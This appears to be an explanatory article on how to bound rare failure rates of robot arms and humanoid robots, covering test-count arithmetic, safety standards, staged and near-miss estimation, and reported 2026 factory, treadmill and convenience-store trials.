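One way to set an acceptable failure rate is to weigh the harm of a failure against the benefit of normal operation. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company then needs at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car does more good than harm. Similarly, if an injured hand costs a café $10,000 and each mug the arm moves saves ten cents of labour, the arm breaks even at one injury per 100,000 mugs.

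### From trials to years

The table converts the zero-failure bound into time. The third column uses the 2.4 minutes of labour per trial from the OpenVLA evaluation and a working year of 2,000 hours. The last column uses AutoEval's best rate of about 850 trials in 24 hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | One person, by hand | One AutoEval station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 120 hours | 3.5 days |
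| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 6 years | 1 year |
| One in a million | 3 million | 60 years | 10 years |

Neither rate accounts for a tester who disturbs the robot. Ten automatic stations could finish the last row in a year, but the three million trials would wear out 15,000 sets of fingertips and 3,000 grippers, which would cost $10.5 million at the invented prices used earlier. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half. The lab would probably also have replaced the policy long before the test ended, so the clean record would apply to the old one.

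### The case against relying on tests alone

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this objection about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For systems such as aircraft controls, the target can be one failure per billion hours, and one copy of the system would take about 114,000 years to run that long. They also rejected the idea of having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions outvote a faulty one. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, and showing that would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

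Littlewood and Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who initially knows little about a system and watches it run for some time without failure should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failure. For the mug arm, with a uniform prior, 50 slides without a strike leave a chance of about one half that the next 50 will include one.

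*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

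The usual reply is that testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence, because engineers already know something about the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to use such knowledge cautiously. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The calculation then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

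Suppose the lab wants to be 95% sure that the mug arm strikes the hand in at most one slide in 10,000. The arm's design already gives the lab some confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. In the worst case, if the rate is higher than one in a million, it is just above one in 10,000, because an unacceptable rate is hardest to detect in tests when it is barely over the limit.

| Confidence before the test | Clean slides needed |
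|---|---|
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the lab starts from 50% confidence, it needs almost as many slides as the ordinary bound would require. If it starts from 90%, it needs a quarter as many, but most of its final confidence then comes from the design argument. The reply is therefore correct, but the 90% still has to be justified. That is hard to do for a learned policy because, unlike with a spring or a fuse, nobody can predict its behaviour from its design.

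An argument that doesn't depend on the policy is much stronger. If the arm's motors are too weak to hurt a hand, or a separate device cuts their power when a hand comes close, the policy can behave badly without injuring anyone.

### Failure rates in safety standards

Machine builders already use numerical failure limits for devices of this kind. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels by how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

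| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, required performance level d unless a risk assessment justified something else. It also required that no single fault disable the safety function. The 2025 edition states the requirements in more detail.

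These limits apply to functions such as the emergency stop and the speed limiter. They don't restrict how often a learned policy may drop a mug or reach towards a hand. The standard assumes that the safety function will still work when the rest of the control system behaves incorrectly.

Demonstrating level d by running a robot would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one arm, so manufacturers instead calculate the failure rate from data on individual components and the layout of the circuits. A common layout has two channels that can each stop the arm. The second channel helps little if one cause can disable both, and Butler and Finelli had the same worry about separately written programs. ISO 13849-1 addresses this with a checklist that awards points for precautions such as keeping the cables apart. The checklist is based on engineering judgment, and no experiment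 confirms it at one failure in a million hours.

### Multiplying the stages of a failure

A rare failure often needs several less rare things to go wrong in sequence, and the lab can measure each one separately. For the mug arm to injure a hand, the gripper has to come close to it, fail to stop, and then hit it hard:

P(hard strike) = P(close) × P(contact, if close) × P(hard, if contact)

Suppose the lab runs 100 trials in each stage. It begins with ordinary slides and counts how often the gripper comes within five centimetres of the dummy hand. In the next stage, every trial starts with the dummy in the gripper's path. In the last, the lab switches off the stop and lets the gripper hit the dummy, whose sensor shows whether the force exceeds a limit. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, lists such limits by body part.

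| Stage | Result | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper comes close | 3 of 100 | 9.0% |
| Gripper touches the hand, if close | 0 of 100 | 4.0% |
| Touch exceeds the force limit | 0 of 100 | 4.0% |

A Bonferroni correction for three bounds raises the confidence level of each from 95% to 98.3%. Multiplying the bounds gives 0.015%, or about one slide in 6,900. The 300 trials take 40 staff-hours at the pace of the mug test. If all 300 were direct trials without a strike, the bound would be 1.0%. Reaching 0.015% directly would take more than 20,000 slides without a strike, or about 2,700 staff-hours.

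The method assumes that the trials for each stage resemble the situations in which that stage would really occur. If they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 2% of slides, and in those slides the gripper comes close half the time and never stops. In normal light it comes close in 2% of slides and always stops. The true contact rate is then 1%. A lab that tests the stop in randomly chosen light will see it fail in 2% of trials, multiply that by the 3% of slides in which the gripper comes close, and conclude that contact happens in 0.06% of slides. That is about 17 times too low, because low sun accounts for a third of the close approaches but only 2% of the stop trials.

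In simulation, researchers can avoid this problem by saving the exact state at each close approach and starting the next stage from those states. A physical lab can only approximate them. It could reproduce the light, the mug and the arm's speed from the three close approaches it recorded, but three is a small sample. The last stage has the same weakness, because an arm that failed to stop may have been moving faster than usual.

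A separate safety stop could serve as one of the stages, with its failure probability calculated rather than measured. If the stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a weekly check reveals any fault, it is out of action about 0.008% of the time on average. Multiplying this by the 9.0% bound on close approaches gives about one contact in 130,000 slides. The lab would still have to test for a sleeve that the sensor can't see, or an arm moving too fast to halt in five centimetres, because the calculation covers only faults in the stop's own parts.

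### Extrapolating from near misses

A distance sensor measures how close every slide came to a strike, including the slides without one. If the closest distances become steadily rarer towards zero, the lab can fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to zero to estimate how often contact occurs. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used a similar approach in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* to estimate crash frequencies at road junctions from how narrowly vehicles missed one another.

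The standard curve for this purpose is the generalized Pareto distribution. Let *x* be how far inside a chosen threshold the gripper comes. Among the slides that cross the threshold, the share that go at least that far is

(1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. With a negative *ξ* the tail stops at a definite distance. At zero it falls off exponentially, and with a positive *ξ* it falls off more slowly.

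Suppose 30 of 300 slides bring the gripper within 10 centimetres of the dummy hand, and on average it comes 2 centimetres inside that threshold. A strike means going the full 10 centimetres. The predicted rate depends heavily on *ξ*, even when *σ* is adjusted to keep the average at 2 centimetres:

| Shape *ξ* | Predicted strike rate |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | zero |
| −0.2 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,500 |
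| 0.2 | 1 in 580 |

With thirty near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.2, so the data are compatible with every row. If the best estimate of *ξ* were zero, a value two standard errors higher would give a strike rate of about 0.24%. That is below the 1.0% bound from 300 clean slides, but the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data.

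The assumption is reasonable if strikes are more extreme versions of near misses, as when the arm brakes a little later each time. It fails if strikes have a different cause. For example, if an arm stays 12 centimetres from the hand on every ordinary slide but hits it when a camera cable comes loose, the distances recorded before the cable came loose would make the arm look safe.

### Records from robots in use

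Deployed robots accumulate tasks much faster than a lab can. If 100 cafés each had a robot arm that moved 200 mugs a day, they would reach three million moves in 150 days. Their records would also include disturbances at their real frequency, which a lab would have to estimate.

The bound from such records holds only if every arm runs the same policy. If the maker updates the policy once a month, each version gets about 600,000 uses, and a month without failures gives a bound of five in a million. To count evidence from the previous version, the maker has to argue that the update didn't introduce a new weakness.

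Strikes also have to be reported. Unreported strikes weaken the bound just as unnoticed touches do in the lab, and the maker probably never hears about a light touch on a customer's sleeve. Incident records are most reliable for events that people can't ignore, such as injuries and insurance claims. Customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, because the arms are already working among them. A cautious maker would start with the arms behind a screen or with someone standing by.

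Fleets of the necessary size may already exist. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. About 18% of them, or roughly 4,000, went to manufacturing and logistics, while more than 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection. If each of those 4,000 robots performed 1,000 tasks a day, together they would perform four million. But they come from competing companies and do different jobs, so their totals can't simply be added together.

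### Long factory runs

Several companies ran robots for long periods in 2026 and published the totals. In one of the cleanest records, robots from the Chinese humanoid maker AGIBOT completed 2,283 pick-and-place operations in an eight-hour factory shift with no errors and no human intervention, according to the Pudong government's *From stage to factory floor* (2026). If the operations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.13%, which still allows an average of more than one error a day at 1,000 operations a day.

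In June AGIBOT streamed six days of work at a tablet factory in Nanchang, and it reports 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99% (AGIBOT, 2026). If that percentage is rounded, between four and nine tasks failed. Nine failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 4,100 tasks, or one failure every four days at 1,000 tasks a day. This is far lower than any bound a lab could show with 50 trials, provided that the failures were independent and the company counted them all. In its statement, the company doesn't describe the failures or say how often people stepped in.

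The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per task or per tablet. The line produced 17,625 tablets during those six days, so each one involved three or four robot tasks. The six failures amount to one in 10,800 tasks, but if each spoiled a different tablet, they would amount to one in about 2,900 tablets. The hours are uncertain too, because AGIBOT elsewhere gives about 100 cumulative hours for its factory livestream in late June.

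Figure AI, an American company, planned to stream its Figure 03 robots sorting parcels for eight hours in May but continued for about 200. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas* (2026) gives a total of 249,560 parcels, sorted by several robots taking turns in shifts of three or four hours. Human Progress' *humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* quotes a report that no hardware failed. That doesn't cover sorting errors, which a customer would care about at least as much.

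Sorting 249,560 parcels without a hardware failure gives an upper bound of one failure in 83,000 parcels. If one robot was sorting at a time, this is the same bound as one failure in 67 hours. The hours are probably the more useful figure, because hardware wears out with use and heat. Publishing only the runs that go well would invalidate the bound, but extending the run while it was going well doesn't, because a robot with a higher failure rate would still have had less than a 5% chance of sorting that many parcels without a failure.

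### Nine days on a treadmill

On 19 October 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. He described the walk as a side project meant to push it until something broke. *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (Schock, 2026) reports that the robot was still walking when he posted the figures, so the announcement describes no failure to learn from.

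Figure didn't publish a test protocol or a record of maintenance and interventions. Le Fil Robotique notes that the video shows a power cable and that the company didn't say whether one robot walked all nine days or whether it stopped for repairs. If one robot walked all nine days without a breakdown, the upper bound on its breakdown rate is one every three days. Counting the 1.2 million steps separately doesn't tighten this bound, because they were nearly identical steps by one machine on a flat belt, and the count only expresses the nine days in a smaller unit.

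The test gives labs that worry about wear some evidence that the joints and motors last. But the robot carried nothing and met no obstacles, and no one is reported to have pushed it, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often the robot would fall in a busy kitchen.

### Twenty-four hours in a shop

AGIBOT's trial in a Shanghai convenience store came much closer to an adversarial test. Six of its wheeled G2 robots worked there for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, with real customers and a live video stream. The company invited people to make the work difficult. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that people mixed ordinary and sugar-free cola, moved chewing gum to the wrong places and blocked the aisles with boxes and their own bodies. Someone also shook a container while a robot tried to pick up food from it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid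 robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
| Fetching or delivering products | 369 |
| Checking or restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Łysoń points out that the greetings, 39.5% of the total, are hardly comparable to handling objects. Without them, 1,047 tasks remain.

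Four robots passed the company's assessment and two failed. The shelf-stocking robot was too slow to act on its own. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night shift, left its route and wandered out of the shop. Gasgoo also mentions a smaller error, that a robot that passed occasionally dropped a corn cob. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a Chinese account of the livestream, reports another, that the cleaning robot threw away a customer's food. It also lists the criteria for passing: time on duty, number of services, performance under pressure across the four shifts, and customer ratings. A robot could do well on all four and still have an unacceptable rate of rare failures.

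These totals count completed tasks, not attempts, so they can't give a failure rate. They also don't show how many tasks somebody disturbed. An AGIBOT vice president told Gasgoo that the company tracked success on the first attempt, human takeovers and recovery times, which are the figures an outsider would need. Łysoń writes that AGIBOT has not released complete, independently verified data on interventions or downtime.

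The robot left the shop once in 24 hours. By a rough calculation at 95% confidence, that is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from once in 40 days to more than five times a day. A shop owner would want to know the actual rate and whether the full bin caused the robot to leave. Filling the bin another 50 times and watching the robot would answer the question about the bin in an afternoon or two.
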